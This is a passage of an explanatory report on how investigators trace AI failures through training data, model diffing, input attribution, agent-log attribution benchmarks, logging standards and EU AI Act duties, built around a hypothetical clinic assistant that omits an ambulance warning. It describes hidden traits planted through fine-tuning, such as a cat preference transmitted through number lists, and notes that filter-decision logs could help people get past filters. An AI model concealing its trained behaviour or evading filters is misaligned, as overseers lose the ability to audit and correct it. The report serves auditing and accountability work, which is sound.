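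The researchers traced part of the problem to the way these methods measure error. If the model gives a word probability *p*, the usual measure multiplies that word's contribution by 1 − *p*. A word the model predicts with 99 percent confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth as much, even if it is the fact being traced. Without that factor, the methods found more of the right documents. On an existing benchmark, removing the documents TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on the facts by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent before. For EK-FAC the drop grew from 30 to 46 percent, but the researchers had also begun judging each document only by its ten highest-scoring tokens. If removing the top-ranked documents has little effect, the reason may therefore be poor scoring, and the training data may still be the source of the behaviour.

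People who fine-tune closed models could try scoring their data on an open-weight model instead. Paulo and colleagues found that scores carry over between models to some extent, but work best on the model that produced them.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

An investigator who cannot get the fine-tuning data may still be able to learn what the data was about by comparing the original model with the fine-tuned one, a method called model diffing. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed both models the openings of 10,000 ordinary web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At each of the first five tokens, they recorded the activations (the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer) in a middle layer. They then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged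 the differences across the texts at each position.

They read this difference in two ways. The first converts it into the words it most resembles inside the model, which included "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice. The second, steering, adds an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers everyday requests. One steered model had been trained only on lists of numbers generated by a model with a preference for cats. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered "a cozy cat coffee".

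To test whether the traces were useful, the researchers gave them to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned to do. With the traces and up to five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose of 91 percent of them. An agent without the traces did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions. The agent with the traces got most of the finer details right for only 30 percent of the models.

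The traces depend on narrow training data. When the researchers mixed equal amounts of ordinary pretraining text and fine-tuning text, the agent's average score fell to a level that meant it could name the broad subject at best. Adding just one part ordinary text to ten parts fine-tuning text weakened the traces considerably, though it also made one of the three models learn less of what it was supposed to. General training as a chat assistant left almost no trace, while more realistic training for a particular field left a partial one.

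Minder and colleagues also replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that contained the trace with the same part of the original model's, and the fine-tuned model became worse at predicting the fine-tuning text. The trace therefore affects what the model does, but the experiment does not connect it with any particular harmful reply.

In the clinic's chain, the method would probably reveal that the fine-tuned model had learned about medical appointments, which everyone already knows. The method would be more useful to a buyer who suspects that a supplier has concealed what it trained a model on. The buyer would need the weights of both the base model and the fine-tuned model, and might first have to find out which base model the supplier used. The comparison may not require the exact model that the fine-tuning started from, though. In a smaller test on two model families, the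 agent did about as well when the researchers used the raw pretrained model instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned.

### Tracing an error to words in the input

Input attribution asks which words in front of the model led to a particular error. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, begin with the first token at which an answer goes wrong and look for an alternative that would have put it back on course. They then calculate

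Δ = score of the wrong token − score of the better token

and work backwards through the layers, dividing Δ among the tokens of the input. A positive share means that a token favoured the error, and a negative share means that it favoured the better choice.

In one example, a user asked for an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style, without commas. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The method showed that the word "commas" in the instruction had not made this error less likely, whereas it clearly did in a larger Qwen3 model.

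Tan and colleagues checked the scores on 60 failures by masking the highest-scoring input tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong output. This took 1.7 tokens on average and worked every time. A simpler method needed 3.7 tokens and failed in about 3 percent of cases.

Masking is an intervention, so these results are evidence that the error depended on the masked tokens. However, the test counted a success whenever the model abandoned the wrong token, even if its final answer was bad, and it compared scoring methods only with one another, without a baseline of masking tokens at random. It also does not show where the model learned to respond to those words that way.

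Only 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, met the researchers' conditions for using the method. The others were usually excluded because no single replacement token would have corrected the answer. Many errors in mathematics remained unexplained even after the researchers traced the scores between layers. In one, the model started calculating a power correctly but then wrote a wrong digit, and nothing in the input explained why.

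People also had to interpret the results. Two annotators put between 47 and 71 percent of cases in the same category, depending on the benchmark, before they agreed on common definitions. After discussing the definitions, they agreed on 88 percent of a set of coding failures. All the models had 8 billion weights or fewer.

For the clinic, the method might show that the line "Do not give medical advice" made the model more likely to choose the booking over a call for an ambulance. The supplier could then test this by deleting the line and replaying the message a few hundred times. The replays would provide the evidence, after attribution had suggested which line to test first.

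### Connecting failed answers with pretraining text

In *Where RL Breaks*, Wang and Chen (2026) try to trace failures in school mathematics back to pretraining. They start with reinforcement learning, in which a program marks a model's attempts right or wrong and training makes the successful ones more likely. They wanted to know what the base model lacked when this training failed, and chose OLMo 2 because its pretraining data are public.

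They collected the model's attempts late in training and looked for short phrases that often appeared in wrong answers. For a phrase *g*, they calculated

*a*(*g*) = share of the attempts containing *g* that were correct

In the 1-billion-weight OLMo model, attempts that contained "Let's recheck" were correct 5.6 percent of the time. About 7 percent of attempts contained at least one of 66 such phrases, and these attempts succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the rest. The model could often solve the problem, since another of its five attempts was correct for 46 percent of the affected questions.

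This is an association, as Wang and Chen acknowledge. They did not insert "Let's recheck" into good attempts to test whether it made them worse, and a model may write the phrase because its attempt is already going wrong.

Because the training data was open, the researchers could also search it for the phrases. The search ruled out the obvious guess, that examples of people rechecking their work were rare in the data. The typical failure phrase matched 57,000 documents in one of OLMo's training collections, while phrases from successful attempts, such as "pizza is cut into", matched about 950. The failure phrases were common in the data, but the model hadn't learned what to do after writing them. Nobody could have told these two explanations apart without the data.

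#### Whether the repair worked

Wang and Chen then gathered 35 million tokens of text from around the failure phrases, trained the base model on it, and repeated the same reinforcement learning. As a control, they did the same with text from around neutral phrases such as "step 1". The repair seemed to help most when they applied it before mid-training, a later stage of training on selected text. They ran each version three times.

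| Extra text | Percent correct in each run | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2, 38.2, 37.9 | 37.4 |
| Around neutral phrases | 35.6, 35.8, 37.1 | 36.2 |
| Around failure phrases | 39.2, 38.9, 36.5 | 38.2 |

The repair beat the control by 2 points, partly because the neutral text seems to have slightly lowered scores. It beat using no extra text by 0.8 points, which the researchers regard as noise. The 2-point gap is uncertain too, since chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight, by an ordinary t-test on these six runs. The repair also beat the control in 10 of 11 settings on school mathematics and mixed questions. That is more persuasive than any one result, though most of those comparisons used a single run.

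There is less evidence that the repair worked by fixing the failures it targeted. In the run the researchers analysed most closely, the repaired model used the failure phrases almost twice as often. Its success rate after using them rose from 25.7 to 29.2 percent, but the neutral text raised it almost as much, to 28.7 percent. The success rate of attempts containing "Let's recheck" rose only from 5.6 to 6.3 percent.

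Missing skills looked easier to repair. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, none of 56 attempts containing "the inverse of A" succeeded before the repair, while about half of 2,219 did afterwards. Such striking examples may not be typical, because success rates fell when an appendix counted all the phrases used to select that model's repair text, from 41.2 to 37.0 percent with one set of phrases and from 36.7 to 31.9 percent with another.

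The repair also didn't always require knowing the failures. When the researchers applied it to the finished OLMo base model, 35 million tokens from a curated collection of mathematical web pages led to a score of 60.7 percent, compared with 60.6 for targeted text. More text was no better and sometimes much worse. A billion tokens of targeted text halved the Qwen model's average score before reinforcement learning began.

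None of this shows that the original documents caused the failures. To test that, Wang and Chen would have had to remove or rewrite those documents and pretrain the model again. They added text instead, which can improve a model whether or not the original documents were at fault. For a closed model, an outsider with a set of marked questions could collect the failure phrases through an API, but only the developer could search the pretraining data for them. Qwen's weights are open, but Alibaba has not published the pretraining data, so the researchers had to search OLMo's. Adding the text they found raised the smallest Qwen model's score from 74.5 to 75.4 percent, but this does not show what that model was originally trained on.

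## What would have to be recorded to reconstruct a failure?

A controlled replay requires the exact text the model received and the model itself, configured as it was that evening. Six weeks later, the clinic's supplier will have neither unless someone saved them before the failure.

To run the same model, an investigator needs to know the base model, the fine-tuned version the host had loaded, and how the host was serving it, including the numerical precision, chat template and software version. To give it the same text, they need the system prompt, the patient's messages, the retrieved passages and the calendar's replies. They also need the temperature and other sampling settings, because a model that leaves out the ambulance in 22 percent of replies at one temperature may do so less often at another. They need the original output to compare with the replay, and the time of the original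 run, which helps to identify any component without a version label.

Filter decisions would have to be recorded too, though they are easy to forget. Suppose the model told the patient to call an ambulance, and a filter enforcing the rule against medical advice deleted the sentence. Replaying the model alone would produce the warning almost every time, and the investigator might conclude that the model had happened to omit it for this patient.

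Here is an invented record of the clinic's failure, with the companies that would normally hold each entry.

| Field | Entry | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Request identifier | 7c1e09… | Application deployer, host, calendar vendor |
| Time | 3 November 2026, 19:42:07 | The same three, each by its own clock |
| Base model | File hash 9f2c… | Base model developer, fine-tuner |
| Fine-tuned model | Booking model 4, file hash b07e… | Fine-tuner, host |
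| Serving configuration | 8-bit weights, chat template 3, server software 2.14 | Host |
| System prompt | Version 31 | Application deployer |
| Patient's messages | Chest pain since lunch, wants to see a doctor | Application deployer, patient, host if it keeps text |
| Retrieved document | Urgent symptoms sheet, 2022 version, second paragraph | Application deployer, clinic |
| Tool call and result | Asked for the earliest slot, got Thursday 10:00 | Application deployer, calendar vendor |
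| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed | Application deployer (as requested), host (as applied) |
| Filter decisions | Host's filter passed the reply; deployer had none | Whoever runs each filter |
| Output | Confirms Thursday 10:00, no mention of an ambulance | Application deployer, patient, host if it keeps text |

The application deployer holds more of this information than anyone else, but only the host knows the serving configuration. The request took two calls to the model, one to ask for free slots and one to write the reply, so a full record includes the input, settings and output of each call.

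A hash identifies a file but can't be used to recover it. If the host deletes booking model 4 when version 5 arrives, the record will still identify the exact model, but nobody will be able to run it. Somebody has to keep the retired weights, along with every old version of the prompt and of the clinic's sheet. A model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up about 7 gigabytes.

Even then, the record is not enough if the replayed model makes a request the original did not. Given a different system prompt, it might check the calendar for a slot that same evening, and the record has no reply to that request. The supplier would need a copy of the calendar as it stood on 3 November, or a stand-in that gives plausible replies.

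### Joining the logs without pooling them

The request identifier lets these companies match their records without building a common database. The deployer's software generates a long random number for each patient message and sends it with every request to the host and the calendar vendor, which record it in their own logs. When the patient complains, the deployer looks up the number for her message and asks the other two companies for the log entries that contain it. The host reveals nothing about its other customers.

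Any one company, such as a reseller, can break the link by forwarding the request without the number. The firms on either side then have to match their logs by time and length of text, which is hard when a host handles thousands of requests a second. The link also lasts only as long as the shortest log retention period among the companies.

The number has to be random, because one built from the patient's phone number would identify her to every supplier. Even a random number lets anyone who obtains two of the logs match them up. The deployer can reduce that risk by using a different number with each supplier and keeping a list of which numbers belong together.

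The base model developer and the fine-tuner took no part in the request, so they have no entry for it. The file hashes connect their training records to the request instead.

Joined logs show whose system did what, but that doesn't establish who is responsible for it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that current protocols for AI agents can show that an agent existed and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it.

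### The state of the logging standards

Companies can join their logs easily only if they name the same things in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common formats for recording what software does and has been extending them to AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a span, the record of a single operation such as one call to a model.

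The basic fields cover part of the clinic's record: the model requested, the model that replied, the temperature, the seed if the customer sent one, and the number of tokens in and out. Logging software that follows the conventions should leave out instructions, messages, outputs, retrieved documents and tool results unless the application's developer chooses to record them. With the default settings, a log of the clinic's failure would show a booking model, a temperature of 0.7 and a reply of about 20 tokens, but nothing about chest pain.

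Even with everything switched on, the log has no dedicated field for the version of the system prompt, the host's numerical precision or chat template, or the decision of a filter. The entry for a retrieved document needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so it could point to a sheet that the clinic has since rewritten. OpenTelemetry acknowledges that even the provider's name may be wrong, because many hosts accept requests in OpenAI's format and the logging software can't always tell them apart.

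For sensitive text in live products, the conventions recommend storing the content separately and logging only a reference to it. This is sensible advice, but a common format for those references was still only planned.

OpenTelemetry labels all of this as under development. Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026 and had not officially released them by 21 August. The fields described here come from the version before the move, and their names may change.

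ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard for AI logging, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system. National standards bodies voted on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reports that by June it had reached the final draft stage, ahead of its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, which was at the enquiry stage. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed the international standard as a final draft in September. Both standards bear on the logging duties in the EU's AI Act, so companies have been preparing to meet those duties without a finished standard to follow.

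### Can a reader find the fault in a full log?

Researchers have tested how well people and models can find the cause of a failure by reading its log, mostly with logs from teams of AI agents. In such a team, several model-driven programs take turns at roles such as planning, browsing the web or checking the others' work. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 failures from 127 of these systems into a benchmark called Who&When. For each failure, the task is to name the agent and the step responsible.

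Their definition of the responsible step is close to a controlled replay. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, leave everything before it alone, and let the system carry on. The responsible step is

*t*\* = the smallest *t* at which the correction turns failure into success

Three experts read the logs and judged what would have happened with these corrections, but nobody ran them. The work took the experts 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels before they discussed the cases.

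GPT-4o was best at naming the agent when it read the whole log at once, with 53.5 percent accuracy. It was best at finding the step when it went through the log one step at a time, but its accuracy was still only 14.2 percent, compared with about 12 percent for random guessing. Accuracy fell to nearly zero on the longest logs, which had more than 90 steps.

The same methods were more useful when their results were combined. Across all the failures of one system, every method correctly identified the agent most often at fault. A supplier with hundreds of complaints could therefore learn which component to examine first, even if it couldn't trust the explanation of any single case.

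#### What the missing inputs cost

The Who&When dataset records what each agent wrote but not what it was given. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that the missing inputs alone make at least 21 percent of the dataset's failures impossible to attribute reliably. Their own benchmark of 220 failures from three systems also records each agent's full input, its tool calls and the design of the system.

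The best method tested for reading logs found the right step 30 percent of the time when it had all the available information. That fell to 23 percent without the description of the system, 19 percent without the inputs, and 17 percent without either. The inputs mattered most, but recording them in full also raises the most serious privacy objections.

Chen and colleagues then let the method rerun the system to check the steps it had picked out from the log, but accuracy rose only to 33 percent. The reruns were of little help when the step that caused the failure wasn't among those picked.

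The answer also depends on a convention. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent responsible for checking facts misses it, Chen and colleagues assign the failure to the checker, because the task could still have succeeded if the checker had caught the error. In the clinic's chain, that rule would assign the failure to the application deployer if it had installed a filter for emergencies that didn't work, but not if it had never installed one. An engineer could reasonably use this rule to decide what to repair, but it's a poor way to decide who was at fault.

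#### Signals inside the model that reads the log

By late 2026, scores on Who&When had risen a good deal. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran each log through a Qwen model and trained a small network on the model's internal activations at each step to rank the steps by how likely each was to have caused the failure. The network ranked the right step first 45.4 percent of the time on the benchmark's shorter logs from automatically generated systems and 33.3 percent of the time on its longer logs from a hand-built one.

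Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked whether small models do badly at this because they can't find the failing step or because they fail to report it. They took seven open models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. For each step of a log, they recorded the activations *x* at the step's last token and trained a probe, a simple formula that gives the step a score:

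*s*(*x*) = *w* · *x̂* + *b*

*x̂* is *x* after rescaling, and training on labelled failures sets *w* and *b*. The probe names the step with the highest score.

The probes beat the best of three prompting methods for every model on both kinds of log. With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the probe found the failing step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, compared with 14.3 percent for prompting. The researchers call this a "knows-but-won't-say gap". They narrowed it with a technique called grafting, which finds the parts of the model that attend to the failing step and feeds the step those parts select into the parts that write the answer.

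| Right step found on Who&When | Short logs | Long logs | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time | 20% | 8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Seven small models, best prompt for each | 11–24% | 4–18% | Zheng and colleagues |
| The same models, grafted | 22–38% | 11–29% | Zheng and colleagues |
| The same models, probed | 37–48% | 18–29% | Zheng and colleagues |
| ReCast | 45% | 33% | Jin and colleagues |
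| Five frontier models, prompted | 43–52% | 25–39% | Zheng and colleagues |

The last row makes the finding less striking, because the best large models did better than any probe of a small model. When simply asked, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52.4 percent on the short logs and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 39.3 percent on the long ones. The test sets were also small, with only 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one more correct answer on a long log adds 3.6 points.

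The phrase "knows but won't say" is also an overstatement. The probes were trained on labelled examples of the same kind of failure, while the prompted models had no such training, so some of the gap may reflect the probes' training rather than the models' knowledge. Jin and colleagues found that, without a trained probe, a Qwen model's last-layer activations at the failing step looked much like those at other steps. The two results are compatible, since a trained probe can pick out one faint but useful direction among thousands. Together, they suggest that the model isn't withholding a ready answer.

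These probes examine the model that reads the log, not the model that failed. So a clinic's supplier could run one on an open model without access to the weights behind its assistant, and the record would not need to include internal activations.

#### Why the replay is still necessary

ReCast reached 91.4 percent on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted one error in each run and so knew where it was. But ReCast had been trained on other logs from the same benchmark, and random guessing scores 26 percent on it. Planted errors may also be easier to recognise than errors a model makes on its own.

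Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based only on reading a log cannot distinguish a cause from something that happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to the moment in question, change only the suspected part of its history, and let it continue running. They also want proof that the restored system matches the original, a requirement supported by one of their experiments.

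Researchers saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools failed at random, and later restored each state five times. The saved states had identical hashes, and the five copies of each behaved identically in all 24 cases. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases at a 20 percent failure rate. The saved state had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. Comparing the copies with one another would not have exposed the problem, and neither would comparing final results, which were the same in every case.

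A scripted program, not a language model, made the decisions in this experiment, so the results don't show how often such a slip would change an assistant's reply. The clinic's supplier can avoid most of the difficulty by comparing failure rates, which doesn't require reproducing any run exactly. It may have to use this method, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that exact replay may be unavailable on hosted models. The supplier can still check its setup by replaying the unedited record first. If the failure hardly ever appears, the record is probably missing something.

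### What it costs to keep conversations

Storage is the smallest of the costs for a simple assistant. At 20 kilobytes per exchange, a service with 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's, would produce about 1.6 gigabytes of logs a day. Agents that work for a long time are more expensive to log because each call sends the whole history again. If each of *n* steps adds *s* tokens, the logged inputs add up to

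*s* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the log saves the full context every time, a 100-step run takes up about 5 million tokens, although only 100,000 are new. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash removes most of the duplication.

Privacy is a much more serious objection. The patient wrote to her clinic about chest pain and probably doesn't know that a hosting company exists. A record good enough for a replay contains her words, and keeping copies at several firms gives thieves more places to steal them from. The companies also have secrets. The deployer may regard its system prompt as valuable, and a detailed log of filter decisions would help anyone trying to get past the filters.

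Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) shows how privacy rules can slow an investigation even when one company both trains and runs the model. Three overlapping bugs made Claude's answers worse during August and early September. One sent some requests to servers set up for longer inputs, and in its worst hour it affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The other two caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and the missing likely words mentioned earlier. Anthropic's internal controls limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. The company acknowledged that this kept engineers from examining the exchanges they needed to identify or reproduce the bugs.

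Some of that investigation didn't require reading the conversations. If every complaint includes a request identifier, and every request has a record of the type of server that handled it, engineers can compare complaint rates across server types. The serving configuration is among the least private fields in the record, and it may be the most useful one for diagnosing a fault at the host.

#### Logs as evidence against their keeper

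A company that keeps logs for safety can't control who asks for them later. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as evidence. The order covered conversations that users had deleted and API traffic that OpenAI normally erased after 30 days.

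OpenAI said it would store the preserved chats in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could reach, and that the Times would not receive them automatically. Its duty to set aside new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep what it had already saved. The judge later ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats, with identifying details removed, from people who had no part in the lawsuit. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

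Business customers whose API agreements ruled out storage were unaffected because there was nothing of theirs to preserve, and company lawyers have probably noticed this. If logs can only hurt the firm that keeps them, the cautious choice is to keep none, and then nobody can trace the next failure. But logs can also help clear the firm, since a host that can prove it served the right weights at the agreed precision has a much better answer to the clinic than one that deleted everything.

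### Keeping less, or keeping it elsewhere

The simplest compromise is to delete text quickly unless someone reports an incident. The deployer then sends the request identifier to its suppliers, and each keeps the matching entry. This protects the privacy of nearly all patients, since few conversations lead to a complaint. It fails when the complaint arrives after the companies have deleted the text.

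Different retention periods for different fields would help. Version numbers, file hashes, settings and filter decisions reveal little about the patient, so the companies could keep them for years and delete the conversation after a month or two. If the patient still has the messages on her phone, the supplier can combine them with version 31 of the prompt, the 2022 sheet and the calendar vendor's entry to reconstruct the full input.

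Companies can also store a hash of the text instead of the text itself. If the patient later produces her messages, the hash shows whether they match what the model received, but it can't be used to recover messages she has lost. Someone could work out a short message by hashing likely replies, such as "yes" or every possible phone number, and comparing the results, so the company has to mix in a secret random value before hashing.

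Hashes can protect a whole log against tampering as well. Each record *r*ₙ goes into a running hash together with the one before it:

*h*ₙ = hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ)

Changing or removing an old record changes every later value. The keeper could still recompute the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest value with an outsider from time to time. As with signed weights, this doesn't show whether an entry was true when it was recorded.

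Under an escrow arrangement, an independent firm holds the encrypted logs, or just the keys to them, and releases them on agreed conditions. It could also hold retired model weights, so a copy of booking model 4 would remain after its host deleted it. Escrow protects against a supplier that goes bankrupt, or that alters or deletes its records after a complaint. Courts could still obtain the data, and an escrow firm with many clients would be an attractive target for hackers.

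None of these methods ensures that anyone runs the combined test, which matters most for a joint failure like the clinic's. The deployer may refuse to show the fine-tuner its prompt, and the fine-tuner may refuse to release its weights. A trusted investigator could take the prompt to the machines that hold the weights, run the four combinations there and report only the failure rates. Each company would learn how much its own layer contributed without seeing the other's prompt or weights, and the investigator would need only the patient's one conversation, not the whole log. The companies would have to agree in advance on who investigates, who pays and what counts as a failure, because after an injury each of them has a reason to refuse.

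## What does the law require these companies to tell each other?

A law can make companies share records when they will not agree to do so. The most detailed such law is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024 and amended in July 2026. It has one set of duties for companies that put general-purpose models on the market and a much longer set for companies that make or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as programs that screen job applicants.

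The Act calls these companies "providers" and "deployers". Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a provider develops a system or model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The software company that built the booking assistant is therefore the provider of a system, the clinic is its deployer, and the base model developer is the provider of a model.

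Whether the assistant is high-risk depends mostly on what its provider sells it for. The Act's list includes emergency triage of patients but not the booking of appointments. If the software company markets the assistant only for booking, the high-risk duties probably won't apply, even though a booking assistant that leaves out a warning can do as much harm as a triage system that leaves one out. To see what those duties would add, suppose the company also advertises that the assistant sorts urgent patients from the rest.

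### When the duties start

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were behind schedule. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A system on the market by the date that applies to it stays exempt until its provider significantly changes the design. Whether software that is updated every few weeks stays exempt will depend on what counts as a significant change.

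Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who tells whom | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation (Article 53) | Base model developer tells companies that build systems on the model, and authorities on request | August 2025 |
| Help after a change of provider (Article 25) | Original provider tells the new one | December 2027 or August 2028 |
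| Written agreement (Article 25) | Suppliers tell the provider of a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Provider and deployer each keep their own | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Notice of an incident (Article 26) | Deployer tells the provider, then the authorities | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | Provider collects data and reports serious incidents to the authorities | August 2026 on paper |

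The incident-reporting duty in the last row still starts on 2 August 2026, according to *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site that reproduces the Act. The amendment postponed a different chapter, so this date did not change. But the duty binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the postponed chapter contains the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. It is therefore hard to see whom a regulator could hold to the duty before December 2027.

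### What the model's developer must pass on

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a developer must give the companies that build on its model documentation that lets them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the EU AI Act. The minimum contents, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XII*, include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, its architecture, and the type and origin of its training data.

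The developer's evaluation results go in a separate file, which it has to show only to national authorities and the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, when they ask. The software company behind the assistant could learn roughly what kind of text the model was trained on, but it has no clear right to see a test in which the model failed to send people with chest pain to hospital. The company could argue that nobody can understand the model's limitations without that test. The developer could answer that the test is a trade secret, and Article 53 also protects trade secrets.

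The Act requires less of companies that develop open models. A company that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, does not have to prepare either file unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. It still has to publish a summary of its training data. A European firm in Airbnb's position, running a downloaded model without a contract with the developer, might get only the information the developer chose or was required to publish.

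### Becoming the provider of something you changed

A company can take on a provider's duties for a system that somebody else built. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, this happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the software company had sold the assistant for booking only, and the clinic rewrote the assistant's instructions to rank patients by urgency, the clinic would become the provider of a high-risk system, quite possibly without realizing it.

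The software company would then stop being that system's provider, but would have to help the clinic. Under the July amendments, this help includes technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The company doesn't have to provide any of it if it had clearly specified that the assistant was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Software companies will presumably start putting that restriction in their standard contracts.

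Fine-tuners face a different test because they change a model rather than a finished system. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they do not automatically take on the duties of a model provider. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model if the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

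computing = 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

When a fine-tuner trains all the weights of the same model, the test therefore only compares numbers of tokens. If the clinic's base model was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, the fine-tuner would have to train it on more than 1.5 trillion to meet the threshold. Its 6,000 messages from receptionists, at 100 tokens each and with three passes through the data, come to 1.8 million tokens, which is below the threshold by a factor of over 800,000.

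Cursor's vice president said the Kimi base model accounts for a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2. If so, Cursor's own training used three times as much computing as the original model's, which is nine times the threshold. If Composer 2 counts as general-purpose despite its focus on coding, Cursor would have to give documentation to companies that build on the model in the EU. That documentation would cover Cursor's changes but not Moonshot's earlier work.

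The amount of computing used is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. An OLMo model misbehaved on unrelated subjects after training on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and that training would also fall far below the threshold. So the fine-tuner whose data helped cause the missing warning has no documentation duty as a model provider, and its obligations to the software company depend on a contract.

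### The written agreement

Article 25 requires such a contract for high-risk systems. The provider and any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process used in the system must specify in writing the information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. These must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The AI Office may recommend template terms for these contracts, but using them will be voluntary.

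Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, this means the developer of an open-weight model needs a written agreement with every high-risk provider that downloads it, including those it has never heard of.

### Logs and incident reports

Information about a failure starts at the other end of the chain, with the people who see it. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep those logs for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Deployers have the same duty (European Commission, *Article 26*).

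Six months would be long enough for a patient who complains in the sixth week. But each company has to keep only the logs under its control, and some of the most useful ones are elsewhere. In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the think tank CERRE (the Centre on Regulation in Europe), Schnurr (2026) points out that a provider that uses a model through an API typically cannot see the supplier's logs. In the clinic's case, those logs would show the numerical precision and the chat template. The host is neither the provider nor the deployer of the assistant, so neither retention rule applies to it.

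Even complete technical logs can miss the cause of a failure. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors leave out breakdowns in how people and AI systems share work. For example, the clinic's nurse may have believed that the assistant flagged urgent messages, while the software company believed that the nurse read them all, and no log of calls to the model would show that misunderstanding.

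The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs in use, from deployers or other sources. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

When the clinic identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after the provider or the clinic became aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can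 file an incomplete report first and complete it later. If the assistant counts as a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, and device law covers injuries.

The provider must then investigate. Before it tells the authorities, it may not change the system in any way that could affect later findings about the cause. This rule protects the evidence needed for a controlled replay, but it binds only the provider, so a host can delete booking model 4 on its usual schedule without breaking Article 73.

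These articles do not require anyone to tell the fine-tuner or the base model developer. Schnurr also finds no separate duty on suppliers to help with the investigation, so their help depends on the written agreement under Article 25. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* notes that developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but a developer cannot report a failure in somebody else's product until it hears of it. In 2021, Bommasani and colleagues described the lack of a channel for complaints, and that channel is still mostly missing.

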